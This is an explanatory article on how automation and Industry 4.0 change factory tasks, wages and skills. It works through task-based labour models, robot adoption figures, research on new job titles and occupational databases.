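# How automation and Industry 4.0 change job tasks and the skills workers need

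## Industry 4.0, tasks and skills

Automation is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software. Factories have automated since the first mechanical looms, and for the past half-century mainly with industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and production software. Industry 4.0 is a newer form of production, in which a network links machines, products and software, and the system partly controls itself. Researchers study how these technologies affect pay, the number of factory jobs, and the content of the jobs that remain, meaning what people do during a shift and what they must be able to do to get hired. They usually start by breaking jobs down into tasks.

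### Tasks, skills, jobs and occupations

The operator of a computer-controlled machine tool runs a lathe or milling machine that cuts parts by following a program. The careers site VaView lists the core tasks of the work in *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators*. Among them are these:

- mounting and aligning cutting tools and workpieces
- measuring finished parts to check that they meet the specification
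- replacing dull cutting tools
- listening to the running machine for the sound of a dull cutter or too much vibration
- adjusting speed and feed (how fast the tool advances) when the program is faulty or the machine malfunctions

Each line describes a task, a unit of work that produces output. A job is a bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a class of jobs with similar bundles. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists a sample of nine job titles, from "CNC Gear Operator" to "Machine Operator". Two people in the same occupation can therefore spend their days differently, with one setting up machines and the other mostly loading them. An occupation's tasks can also change over the years while its name stays the same. Economists call this within-occupation change, and it does not show up in counts of how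 many people hold the occupation.

A skill is a worker's ability to perform certain tasks. VaView's table of abilities for *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators* lists arm-hand steadiness and near vision first, followed by "problem sensitivity", the ability to notice that something is going wrong. A task can require several skills, some of which are also useful for other tasks. Measuring a part, for example, takes good eyesight and a steady hand, which also helps with aligning a tool. Workers keep their skills when they change jobs or when their employer automates a task, but automation can reduce what the employer will pay for those skills. If a plant buys an automatic gauge, its operators can see as well as before, but the plant has less reason to pay for good eyesight.

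Suppose the gauge measures every part as it leaves the machine and stores the result. It substitutes for the operator's work with calipers, but it may also complement the same operator's work of tracing faults. A technology complements a task if it makes workers' performance of that task more valuable. With a record of every part, the operator can see that the diameter began to drift at ten in the morning, so an hour of fault-finding saves more scrap than it used to. Whether the plant ends up with busier fault-finders or fewer operators depends on costs and on demand for the parts. Economists analyze this with a formal model of tasks.

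### Routine and non-routine tasks

The best-known account of which tasks computers take over is Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their example of such a machine was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards.

A task is "routine" in this sense if people can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not it is boring or repetitive. Autor and colleagues classed truck driving as non-routine, even though drivers do much the same thing every day, because nobody could write down the rules drivers use to interpret road conditions. They took the point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

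They combined this distinction with one between manual tasks and cognitive tasks (those that process information), and predicted that computers would affect each combination differently. The windshield example in the table is theirs, and the other three examples apply their categories to a factory.

| Kind of task | Factory example | Effect of computers predicted in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line | Substantial substitution |
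| Routine cognitive | Recording measurements and calculating averages | Substantial substitution |
| Non-routine cognitive | Working out why a line has begun to turn out faulty parts | Strong complementarity |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning around machines on a crowded shop floor | Little of either |

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. Second, the two kinds of task are imperfect substitutes, so more measurements, for example, cannot make up for a missing diagnosis. Third, more routine input, such as better data, makes people more productive at non-routine tasks. If all three hold, then when computers get cheaper, the industries with the most routine work buy the most computers. Those industries then use less labour for routine tasks and look for more people who can solve problems and coordinate others.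 Autor and colleagues tested this on US data for 1960 to 1998 and found the shift concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the shift was small and statistically insignificant.

A machine can replace a worker without doing the job the same way. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature. The task can also be changed to suit the machine. Autor and colleagues cited the economist Herbert Simon's remark that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. For example, a robot that cannot see can still do its job if a fixture holds every part in exactly the same position. To a fair extent, then, factories create the routine tasks that they automate.

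The boundary of what machines can do has also moved since 2003. Autor and colleagues gave city driving and reading handwriting on cheques as examples of tasks that could not be programmed as rules, and mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology that had so far played little part. Machines now do both tasks because software can learn from examples without anyone writing out the rules. The hypothesis therefore fits the computers of the 1970s to the 1990s better than today's AI-driven machines. In the operator's job, measuring a part was already routine by the 2003 definition. Listening for a dull cutter probably was not, but networked production systems are meant to take over this kind of task.

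### What Industry 4.0 means

The term "Industry 4.0" began as a German slogan. The association of German engineers published the first article on the idea on 1 April 2011, just before the Hannover trade fair, according to *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), an interview published by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Henning Kagermann of the national academy of engineering, Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the federal research ministry wrote the article. The number refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electrified mass production and electronics. In *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, Kagermann and Wahlster (2022) recalled that Chancellor Angela Merkel used the phrase in her speech at the fair two days after the article appeared, and that the aim had been to make the German economy more resilient after the financial crisis. They also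 called the term a "brand". In the United States, the Industrial Internet Consortium promoted similar ideas under another name, according to bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digitalization.

A worn cutting tool illustrates the control loop behind Industry 4.0. Sensors on the machine record its vibration, temperature and power use. (Plants can fit cheap wireless sensors to old machines, so the loop does not require a new factory.) A network carries the readings to a nearby computer, where software compares them with earlier readings and detects the pattern that precedes a broken cutter. The software then slows the feed and requests a replacement tool, while the planning system reassigns waiting parts to another machine. Each machine and each unfinished part has a "digital twin", a software model that mirrors its current state, so the planning system can match what a part still needs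 with what each machine can do. Driverless vehicles then take the parts to their new station.

Inspection changes in the same way. Kagermann and Wahlster describe many small checks during production, often by video camera, instead of one large check at the end.

Kagermann and Wahlster were inventors of the idea of Industry 4.0, and parts of their article promote it more than they survey existing practice. They reported that networked production was a reality in newly built German factories and that maintenance based on predicted wear was already widespread. But they conceded that human experts still had to interpret most of the data by hand, and they set automatic interpretation as a goal for the following decade. Their statement that Industry 4.0 "does not lead to factories empty of people" expresses an intention, so evidence on employment has to come from other sources, such as German surveys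 that record which plants have adopted these systems.

Older automation works without the loop. A stand-alone industrial robot repeats a stored movement, such as lifting a windshield from the same place each time. If the windshield arrives ten centimetres to the left, someone has to step in. A computer-controlled machine tool is more versatile because it can be reprogrammed to make a different part, but people make the decisions that go into the program. In VaView's description of *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Programmers*, the programmer chooses the sequence of cuts, calculates speeds and feed rates, watches the trial run and corrects the errors. The operator then handles problems during production.

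Both machines took over manual work and left most of the monitoring, adjusting and scheduling to people. Networked control extends automation to some of these remaining tasks. When a plant moves from stand-alone robots to Industry 4.0, the change therefore affects a different set of tasks, many of them cognitive, and findings about stand-alone robots may not apply.

### How far robots have spread

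There is no worldwide count of Industry 4.0 systems, but the robot industry tracks the number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports a record 603,000 new installations in 2025.

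| Market | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world total | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% | +20% |
| European Union | about 60,000 | about 10% | −11% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 6% | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | 6% | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | −1% |

Germany installed just under 25,000 robots, 41% of the EU total of about 60,000. China now installs more robots than all other countries together. Popa reports that China's largest buyers were electronics makers, with 96,400 units, ahead of car makers, with 78,900. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its members include robot manufacturers, so its forecasts warrant more caution than its counts of past installations.

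The 2022 Economic Census shows how many US manufacturing workers are employed in plants with robots, which a count of machines does not. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter essay from The Body Problem, reports the main figures from the census tables. Only 6.4% of manufacturing plants had robots, but those plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Robots were present in 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer and in 41% of plants with a thousand or more. Rates were far higher than in other industries among makers of transport equipment, chiefly cars and aircraft, where 15% of plants had robots and those plants employed 49% of the workers.

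The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) counts a plant as having robots if it has at least one active robot, or if it bought one or spent money on robotic equipment that year. The quarter of workers counted as being at such plants includes all their employees, even accountants. The bureau labels the tables experimental, and 60% of the units it approached responded.

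Definitions matter just as much for spending figures. The Body Problem cites a census figure of $3.9 billion for manufacturers' spending on robotic equipment. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports $7.3 billion for manufacturing in 2022, using a different federal survey that also counts cleaning and construction robots but excludes computer-controlled machine tools. A plant full of networked, computer-controlled machine tools could appear in either source as having no robots.

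The Body Problem attributes the gap in robot use between small and large plants to the cost of adapting a robot to a particular plant. The buyer pays for a fixture, a safety cage and weeks of a specialist's time, and a small plant makes too few units to spread that cost over. This is plausible, though the surveys record only which plants have robots and cannot establish why the others don't. In a separate federal survey of firms in 2023, 55% of manufacturers said robots were "not applicable" to their business. Only 8.3% used robots in production, while 31% used specialized software. Most American factory workers are more likely to have encountered automation through software than through robots.

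### AI-driven and humanoid robots in late 2026

Newer robots use cameras and learned software to handle parts whose position varies, and some are human-shaped so they can work at stations built for people. Manufacturers still mostly prefer machines designed for one task, according to Huang (2026) in *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning*, but car makers have begun testing humanoids. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) shows a group of them in field tests at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Loupia (2026), in *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, reports others at Hyundai and Tesla. Both articles cite experts who doubt the promised gains in efficiency. Interia's *Mają ręce, nie męczą się i uczą od ludzi* reports that Volvo staff wearing virtual-reality goggles train a humanoid for monotonous work.

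The most specific results come from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid robots succeed 98% of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts. People succeed 99% of the time, so the robots fail about twice as often. The robots succeed 90% of the time in sorting console covers and folding bins.

*China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026) found that by November, high costs and poor performance had undermined Chinese car makers' attempt to put humanoid robots on assembly lines. Companies were turning to simpler tasks and to robots that work alongside people. Sorting parts, one of the jobs Xiaomi has given its humanoids, was already on the 2003 list of routine manual tasks.

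## How the task model links automation to employment and wages

A robot that sorts parts takes work away from the people who used to sort them, but it can also make the product cheaper, which raises sales and creates work at other stations. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model for comparing these effects and used it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) to explain why US employment growth had slowed. David Autor works through the algebra of the simplest version, which has one kind of worker and one kind of machine, in his MIT lecture slides *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)* (2026).

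### How tasks go to workers or machines

Production requires a range of tasks and, as in the 2003 account, more of one task cannot fully make up for too little of another, so automating some tasks does not make the rest redundant. But workers and machines are interchangeable within a single task. For example, either an operator or an automated gauge can measure a part, and the firm uses whichever costs less per part.

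Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour and checks 60 parts in that time, which comes to 50 cents a part. A gauge that costs $10 an hour and checks 40 parts comes to 25 cents a part, so the firm uses the gauge even though it is slower. The firm would go back to the operator only if the wage fell below $15 an hour.

Consider 100 tasks, ranked from those in which machines have the greatest advantage over people to those in which they have the least. Machines do the first 40, and workers do the other 60. In the simplest version of the model, every task receives the same share of spending, so the labour share, the percentage of the value produced that goes to workers, is 60%. If engineers find a cheaper way to do the next six tasks by machine, workers keep 54 tasks and the labour share falls to 54%. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, a chapter in a handbook of labour economics,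 point out that offshoring works much like automation. An American who assembles phones loses that task whether a robot or a worker in Vietnam takes it over.

In the model, firms switch as soon as the machine is cheaper, which makes the boundary move faster than it does in practice. Autor gives the example of the American telephone company AT&T. When it replaced operators with mechanical switches, it also had to supply new handsets, numbers and directories, and use newspapers, radio and film to teach customers to dial.

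### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Average pay equals the labour share times output per worker:

W = s × (Y / L)

Here W is average pay, s the labour share, Y total output and L the number of workers. This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes these variables to change. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 0.60, average pay is 60. Suppose automation cuts the share to 0.54. For pay to stay at 60, output per worker has to rise by 11.1%, to 60 / 0.54 = 111.1. If it rises by only 5%, pay falls to 56.7. If it rises by 20%, pay rises to 64.8.

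The fall in the labour share is the displacement effect, and the rise in output per worker is the productivity effect. For a small movement of the boundary, I, the model gives both:

d ln W / dI = −1/s + ln(cost by worker / cost by machine)

The left side is roughly the percentage change in pay per unit shift in the boundary. On the right, −1/s is the displacement effect. The logarithm is the productivity effect, which depends on how much cheaper the machine is at the task firms are about to automate.

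The displacement term does not depend on how much the machine saves. If an operator costs 50 cents a part, a gauge that costs 49 cents displaces the operator as fully as one that costs 25 cents. The firm has a reason to buy either, but the 49-cent gauge cuts the cost of measuring by only 2%. The product hardly gets cheaper, so sales hardly grow and little new work appears elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and in their model it is the worst case for workers.

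With a labour share of 0.60, the displacement term is −1.67, and the productivity effect outweighs it only if the machine does the task for less than about 19% of what a worker costs. This calculation assumes a constant stock of machines. If firms can add more machines, a much smaller cost saving is enough.

Technology also creates tasks for people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of radiology, which became a major occupation because of advances in X-ray imaging. In factories, people are needed to program the robots. New tasks like these raise pay by increasing both the labour share (the reinstatement effect) and output per worker. The labour share stays constant only if new tasks arrive as fast as automation removes old ones. If automation is faster, the share falls, although pay can still rise if the productivity effect is large enough.

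The simple model keeps the number of workers constant, so a drop in demand for labor lowers only wages. If people work less when pay falls, the drop also reduces hours or jobs, and wages fall by less.

### Better tools for existing tasks

Much new equipment improves how a task is done without changing whether a worker or a machine does it. A better drill makes workers more productive at drilling, and a better welding robot improves welds that robots were already making. In the simple model, both raise pay and leave the labour share unchanged.

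Acemoglu and colleagues use a fuller version of the task model, in which firms cannot easily replace one task with more of another. In this version, a better drill can hurt the workers who use it. If each worker drills twice as many holes but the factory needs only slightly more of them, the value of each hole drops, and the drillers' pay can drop too. Most of the gain then goes to workers in other tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to the common assumption that technology that "augments" workers must raise their wages.

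| Change in technology | Factory example | Effect on the labour share | Effect on pay of the workers concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool for a task that workers keep | A better drill | Small, in either direction | Can be negative |
| Better machine for a task already automated | A robot that makes stronger welds | Small, in either direction | Positive |
| Automation | A robot that takes over welding from people | Negative | Can be negative |
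| New task for workers | Programming the robot | Positive | Positive |

Better tools and automation can both lower workers' pay, but automation can lower it much more. Acemoglu and colleagues used their model of the US economy to compare two changes that each raise productivity by 1%. In the model, better tools for workers who had not finished high school lowered their pay by 2.1%, while automating their tasks lowered it by 21.9%.

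### Why the supply of machines matters

Take the six newly automated tasks again, and suppose machines do them 30% more cheaply than workers did. Acemoglu and colleagues use about this figure, which they base on estimates for industrial robots in US manufacturing. The result for pay depends on whether firms can get more machines:

| | Constant stock of machines | Unlimited machines at a constant rental price |
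|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | No change | +33% |
| Output per worker | +1.4% | +16% |
| Average pay | −9% | +4% |

If the stock of machines is fixed, firms must spread the same machines over 46 tasks instead of 40, so machine rents rise and the gains go to machine owners. If firms can rent as many machines as they like at the old price, machine owners earn the same return per machine, and competition prevents firms from keeping the savings as profit. The savings then go to workers, because their number cannot grow to meet the extra demand. Autor attributes this result to the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning.

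With one kind of worker and a constant rental price for capital, automation always raises wages. The proof also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Lasting wage losses require different conditions, such as scarce capital or several groups of workers. With several groups, only the average wage has to rise, so some groups can lose while others gain more.

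Capital is most likely to be scarce when automation moves fast, because firms need time to build machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human work), models wages in this period as depending on whether investment keeps up with automation. The economy must invest a larger fraction of its output to keep wages from falling when automation is faster. That fraction also rises with the number of tasks under automation and with the gap between displacement and productivity effects.

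*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) links automation's effect on average wages to the amount of capital per worker. For any given amount, some labour share gives the highest average wage. More automation raises the average wage if the actual share is above that level and lowers it if the share is below. The paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages, even though the labour share would fall. However, it warns that wages could fall in some sectors and that inequality would grow, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital. Its proof also assumes competitive markets, which US data give some reason to doubt.

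### Ripple effects between groups of workers

Suppose a plant automates the loading of machines. Some of the loaders apply for warehouse work, which they can do almost as well as the people already there. Pay in the warehouse falls, although no machine has taken over a warehouse task. Some warehouse workers then look for delivery jobs, and pay falls a little there as well. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. They collect them in a table of numbers, the propagation matrix, which shows how strongly a change in demand for one group affects the pay of every other group:

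changes in pay = propagation matrix × (growth in output − share of tasks lost by each group)

Ripple effects spread the losses from automation to other workers. The loaders lose less than they would if they had no other work to move into, but the warehouse workers bear part of the loss. Automating jobs in the middle of the pay scale can therefore reduce wages at the bottom. New tasks have the opposite effect, because people who move into them stop competing for their old work, which increases demand for the workers who remain there.

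In the model, a group's real pay falls only if automation is concentrated on its tasks, its members cannot easily take over the tasks of unaffected groups, and the machines reduce costs only slightly. Machinists in a town with one factory would be an example, if the machines that replaced them cost only slightly less than their labor. Their real pay might not fall if they had other work to move into or if the machines saved more.

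### US labour demand before and after 1987

In the model, automation always lowers the labour share and new tasks always raise it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) could therefore infer the size of both effects from industry-level data. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the main figures, which are for the total wage bill per head of population. This measure combines pay with the number of people in work.

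Between 1947 and 1987, the wage bill per head grew by 2.5% a year. Automation displaced workers throughout this period, but new tasks fully offset the displacement. The labour share barely moved in manufacturing, construction, services and agriculture, and fell slightly in mining and transport.

Between 1987 and 2017, growth slowed to 1.33% a year, and since 2000 there was almost none. Displacement was much larger than before and reinstatement much smaller. Productivity growth had also slowed, to about 1.54% a year, so there was less output growth to offset the losses. If the new machines had been very productive, output would have grown faster and demand for labour would have held up better, even with the same displacement.

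The pattern is clearest in manufacturing, where the labour share had been stable for the four decades to 1987. Over the next three decades, displacement reduced demand for manufacturing labour by about 30%. This figure excludes any gains from productivity or new tasks, so it does not mean that automation eliminated 30% of factory jobs.

The method treats changes in the labour share as changes in who does which tasks. Economists have other explanations for the share's decline, and *Resolving the automation paradox* lists changes in market structure and demographics among them. For example, if a few large firms gain the power to charge higher prices, profits become a larger part of income even if no machine replaces a worker. The 2019 figures may count some of this effect as automation. A better test would check whether the workers who became worse off were the ones doing the tasks that machines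 took over.

### Estimates for 500 groups of US workers

Acemoglu and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, they compared hourly pay and hours worked per person in 1980 and around 2016.

To estimate how many tasks each group lost, they calculated how much of the fall in each industry's labour share could be predicted from its use of robots, specialized machinery and software. They assigned that part to the groups that did the industry's routine jobs. To estimate how many tasks each group gained, they counted new job titles in official US lists of occupations from 1977, 1991 and 2000. On average, workers lost 19% of their tasks to automation and gained 22% through new ones. Workers without a college degree lost 20% to 30%, while graduates lost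 few tasks to automation and gained more of the new ones.

The table gives the estimates with and without controls. The "with controls" columns compare groups with the same education and gender, and also account for the growth and decline of industries.

| Change in a group's tasks | Relative hourly pay | Pay, with controls | Hours per person | Hours, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation takes 10% | −12% | −13% | −8.2% | −17.5% |
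| New tasks add 10% | +8.5% | +12% | +26% | +6% |

Together, the two measures account for 67% of the differences in wage growth between groups, with 46% from automation and 20% from new tasks. Adding the controls hardly changes the pay estimates but roughly doubles the estimated effect of automation on hours.

The estimate that new tasks increase hours by 26% is much less certain. With the controls, it falls to about 6% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so much of the larger figure reflects differences between education groups and between men and women. Over this period, employment rates rose among women with degrees and fell among men without them, and new tasks are only one possible reason.

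All of these estimates compare groups with one another, so they leave out any gain shared by everyone. A group whose pay fell 12% behind the others may still have earned more in 2016 than in 1980. To estimate actual gains and losses, Acemoglu and colleagues had to use the full model and make assumptions about quantities they could not observe. They applied the 30% cost saving from manufacturing robots to automation in every industry and assumed the same benefit from new tasks. They used a figure from a study of Danish manufacturing for how easily firms substitute one task for another.

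On these assumptions, automation between 1980 and 2016 changed real hourly pay as follows:

| Education | Effect of automation on real pay |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | −8.1% |
| High school diploma | −4.3% |
| College degree | +17.6% |
| Postgraduate degree | +22.9% |

Without ripple effects, the losses would have been about twice as large, at 16.2% for workers without a high school diploma and 10.1% for those with one. A group bore only about 45% of the direct fall in demand for its labor, and competition for tasks spread the rest to other groups.

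Automation raised average pay by 4.4%, a modest gain over 36 years. New tasks added about 7%. Automation has to raise average pay in this model because it assumes competitive markets and a constant rental price for machines, so the increase itself is not a finding. The differences between groups depend more on the data.

### Two puzzles

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge two problems with the model, one of which they call the missing technology puzzle. American workers became much better educated after 1980. A larger supply of graduates should have reduced graduates' pay relative to everyone else's, but their pay advantage grew. Demand must therefore have shifted towards graduates by far more than wages alone suggest. Automation accounts for about 14.5% of this shift and new tasks for about 2.1%. Changes in productivity and price mark-ups across industries add very little, and close to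 82% remains unexplained. Automation can therefore explain more than half of the differences in wage growth, as the full model implies, but only a small part of the shift in demand.

The incidence puzzle concerns how workers absorb a fall in demand for their labour. If employers in a competitive market want 1% less of a group's labour at current wages, pay falls and some people choose to work less, with no further adjustment. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues consider realistic, pay should fall by at most 1% and hours by at most 0.5%. Their central estimates are falls of 1.25% in pay and 1.4% in hours, and the fall in hours is almost three times the predicted maximum.

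They suspect that both puzzles come from treating labour markets as competitive. Many factory workers may earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. If so, employers have an extra reason to automate those jobs, and the workers lose the rent as well as the tasks. People who lose such jobs may want to keep working at that wage but be unable to, which would help explain the large fall in hours. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, automation is no longer guaranteed to raise average pay, because that guarantee depended on competitive markets.

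### Evidence on new kinds of work

New tasks are harder to observe than robots. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of new US job titles spanning eight decades and linked it to census records and patents. They separated patents that automate an occupation's tasks from those that complement what the occupation produces. New titles appeared more often in occupations with many complementary inventions, and automation slowed their appearance. Both kinds of invention tended to arrive in the same occupations. In the last four decades of the study, automation reduced demand for labour more than it had before, while the positive effect of complementary inventions did not grow. This agrees with the 2019 decomposition, although the evidence comes from patents and job titles instead of the labour share.

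By 2018, about 60% of US employment was in job titles added since 1940, according to figures that Autor reproduces from the study. A new title does not always mean a new task, because an employer can rename an old job. Acemoglu and colleagues had to assume that their count of new titles did not reflect such renaming.

MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes a 2026 paper in which the same four economists found that people with new job titles earn more than similar workers in older jobs. This suggests that the titles are not just new names for old work. The wage premium is largest in the newest jobs and fades as more people learn to do them. It is four times larger, and lasts longer, when the new work comes from technology than when it comes from changes in taste, income or population. The economists conclude that the premium pays for scarce expertise,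 an ability that the task requires and few workers yet have.

The same research found that between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers held jobs introduced since 1970. Workers under 30 were the most likely to hold these jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold them than high school graduates. In 1950, much of the new work was in production and offices. Now the largest share is in professional and managerial jobs, and new work for people without a degree is mostly in health and personal services, where pay tends to be lower. Reinstatement can therefore balance displacement across the whole economy without helping a 58-year-old machine operator who has lost their job.

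Factories have created new kinds of work in the past. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large manufacturing plants. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with such a plant than in similar counties without one, and the difference was about twice as large within manufacturing. There was no difference in 1940, before the plants were built, so the plants are the likely cause. People who already lived in these counties in 1940 were also more likely to be doing new work ten years later, so the jobs did not all go to newcomers.

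## What occupational databases show about changing tasks

New job titles show where new kinds of work appear, but not how work changes in occupations that keep their old names. To study those changes, economists use official descriptions of occupations. Governments publish these to help people choose careers and find jobs, so researchers have had to develop their own ways of using them to measure technology.

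### What the databases record

The US database, O*NET, covers about 900 occupations and lists almost 18,000 tasks. Workers report in surveys whether they perform each task in their occupation and how often. For each occupation, O*NET also rates the importance and required level of 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity and written comprehension. Its predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, first appeared in 1939 and was last fully updated in 1977.

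BERUFENET, run by Germany's Federal Employment Agency, divides work more finely, into 4,647 occupations. Experts list the skills each occupation requires and mark each skill as core or additional. The entry for data scientists has 36 skills, including "machine learning" and "project management". BERUFENET does not rate how important a skill is, so one that people use all day counts the same as one they use once a month.

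Researchers can judge how much of the work in an occupation's current description machines could do, which gives an exposure score. Or they can compare descriptions from different years to see which tasks have disappeared and which are new. For a machine-tool operator, loading the machine adds to the exposure score if a robot could do it, even if no plant has bought such a robot. A comparison over time would show that this task had disappeared only if later descriptions no longer included it.

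Exposure scores need only one edition of a database and can cover technology that few factories use yet. Much of the research covered in *AI Impact Review*, the O*NET Center's review of methods for judging AI's effect on work, relies on O*NET data. Comparisons over time show what has changed, but the changes can have any cause, including imports and new products. The task lists can also be out of date. Much of the text in the 1977 dictionary came from earlier editions, so some of its tasks describe factories of the 1960s.

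### Why it matters which tasks remain

Suppose a machine-tool operator's job consists of loading parts, which almost anyone can learn, and tracing faults, which takes years of practice. If a robot takes over the loading, the plant still needs people who can trace faults, and they now spend the whole shift on it. If diagnostic software takes over the fault-tracing instead, only loading is left, and the plant can hire almost anyone. The operator loses one of two tasks in both cases, but pay is likely to rise in the first and fall in the second.

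Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), built a model around this difference. They assume that expertise is hierarchical, so a worker who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. They also assume that tasks come in bundles, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses. This takes no special training, but it is hard to delegate because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. In the standard task model, employers can assign every task separately.

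When an occupation bundles tasks together, the hardest task not done by machines determines who can enter it. Autor and Thompson give each expert task a difficulty t between 0 and 1 and each worker a level of expertise e, and a worker can do a task only if e ≥ t. Machines do the expert tasks with difficulty up to a boundary I. Every occupation also has generic tasks, such as boxing light items, which any worker can do but machines cannot.

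Suppose I rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Before the rise, an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.5 excluded workers with expertise below that level. After it, machines do all the occupation's expert tasks, so anyone can enter. New workers come in, and pay drops to the rate for generic work.

An occupation whose hardest task requires expertise of 0.8 still needs workers with that level of expertise. Machines do more of their supporting tasks, which makes these workers more productive and raises their pay. Workers with less expertise still can't compete with them. Employment in this occupation stays constant, so it falls relative to the occupation that has opened up. The pay increase depends on two further assumptions, that the machines are productive enough and that demand for the occupation's output is elastic, meaning that sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. In this model,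 automation always raises total output but always makes some workers worse off.

Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to new tasks, which the formal model leaves out. The predictions are all relative to other occupations:

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Expertise required | Predicted pay | Predicted employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses harder tasks | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Loses easier tasks | Rises | Rises | Falls |
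| Gains harder tasks | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Gains easier tasks | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Employment moves in the opposite direction from pay in the table because the change is in the supply of workers. Lower requirements increase the number of people who can compete for the work, and higher requirements reduce it. Economists usually expect pay and employment to move together when the change is in demand for an occupation.

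### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical occupations, bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks. In 1980, both did many routine tasks that computers later took over. Bookkeeping clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Stock clerks compiled inventories, calculated prices and checked goods against specifications.

After computers took over some of their tasks, bookkeeping clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that required specialized knowledge. Stock clerks were left mostly with counting, weighing and shelving goods, which takes less training than the work computers took over from them.

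| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Bookkeeping clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980, stock clerks earned about 9% more than bookkeeping clerks. By 2018, bookkeeping clerks earned 46% more than stock clerks.

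Autor and Thompson concede that the fall in bookkeeping jobs has another plausible explanation. Software let each clerk handle more accounts, and businesses may not have needed much more bookkeeping. Employers would then have needed fewer clerks even without a shortage of qualified people. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand is elastic.

Saturated demand explains the rise in pay less easily, because falling demand usually lowers pay. But average pay could still have risen if employers kept their most skilled clerks and let the others go. Across all occupations, Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate changes in who held the jobs from changes in pay for the same kind of worker.

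### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

Two occupations are too few to test a model, so Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that would work for every occupation. They based it on the words in the task descriptions. People in a trade develop short words for things they discuss often and outsiders rarely discuss, such as "conduit" among electricians. The officials who write task descriptions for job seekers mostly avoid jargon, so when they do use a specialized word, the task is probably hard to describe without it.

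Autor and Thompson measured rarity using a 1995 guide to the frequencies of 140,000 words in American school and college texts. A word scores as expert if it is rare and appears mainly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is usually used in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare but appears in writing on many subjects, so it counts as less expert. The scale is logarithmic, with ten points for each tenfold difference in frequency, so "luminance" is about 30 points from "color", which is roughly a thousand times as common.

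A task's expertise is the average score of its words, and an occupation's expertise is the average of its tasks. This departs from the model, in which only the hardest task matters for entry.

Some of the method's scores are obviously wrong. "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" is a physicist's task, but it scores low because all its words are common. "Workpiece" scores as highly expert, although every machine operator knows it. Executives score too low because their tasks have vague descriptions, such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson corrected some scores using a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know.

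Even so, the scores predict pay. In 1980, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16% more, and in 2018 about 31% more. Some of this difference reflects education. Among occupations in the same broad group whose workers have similar education, the difference was about 7% in 1980 and 12% in 2018.

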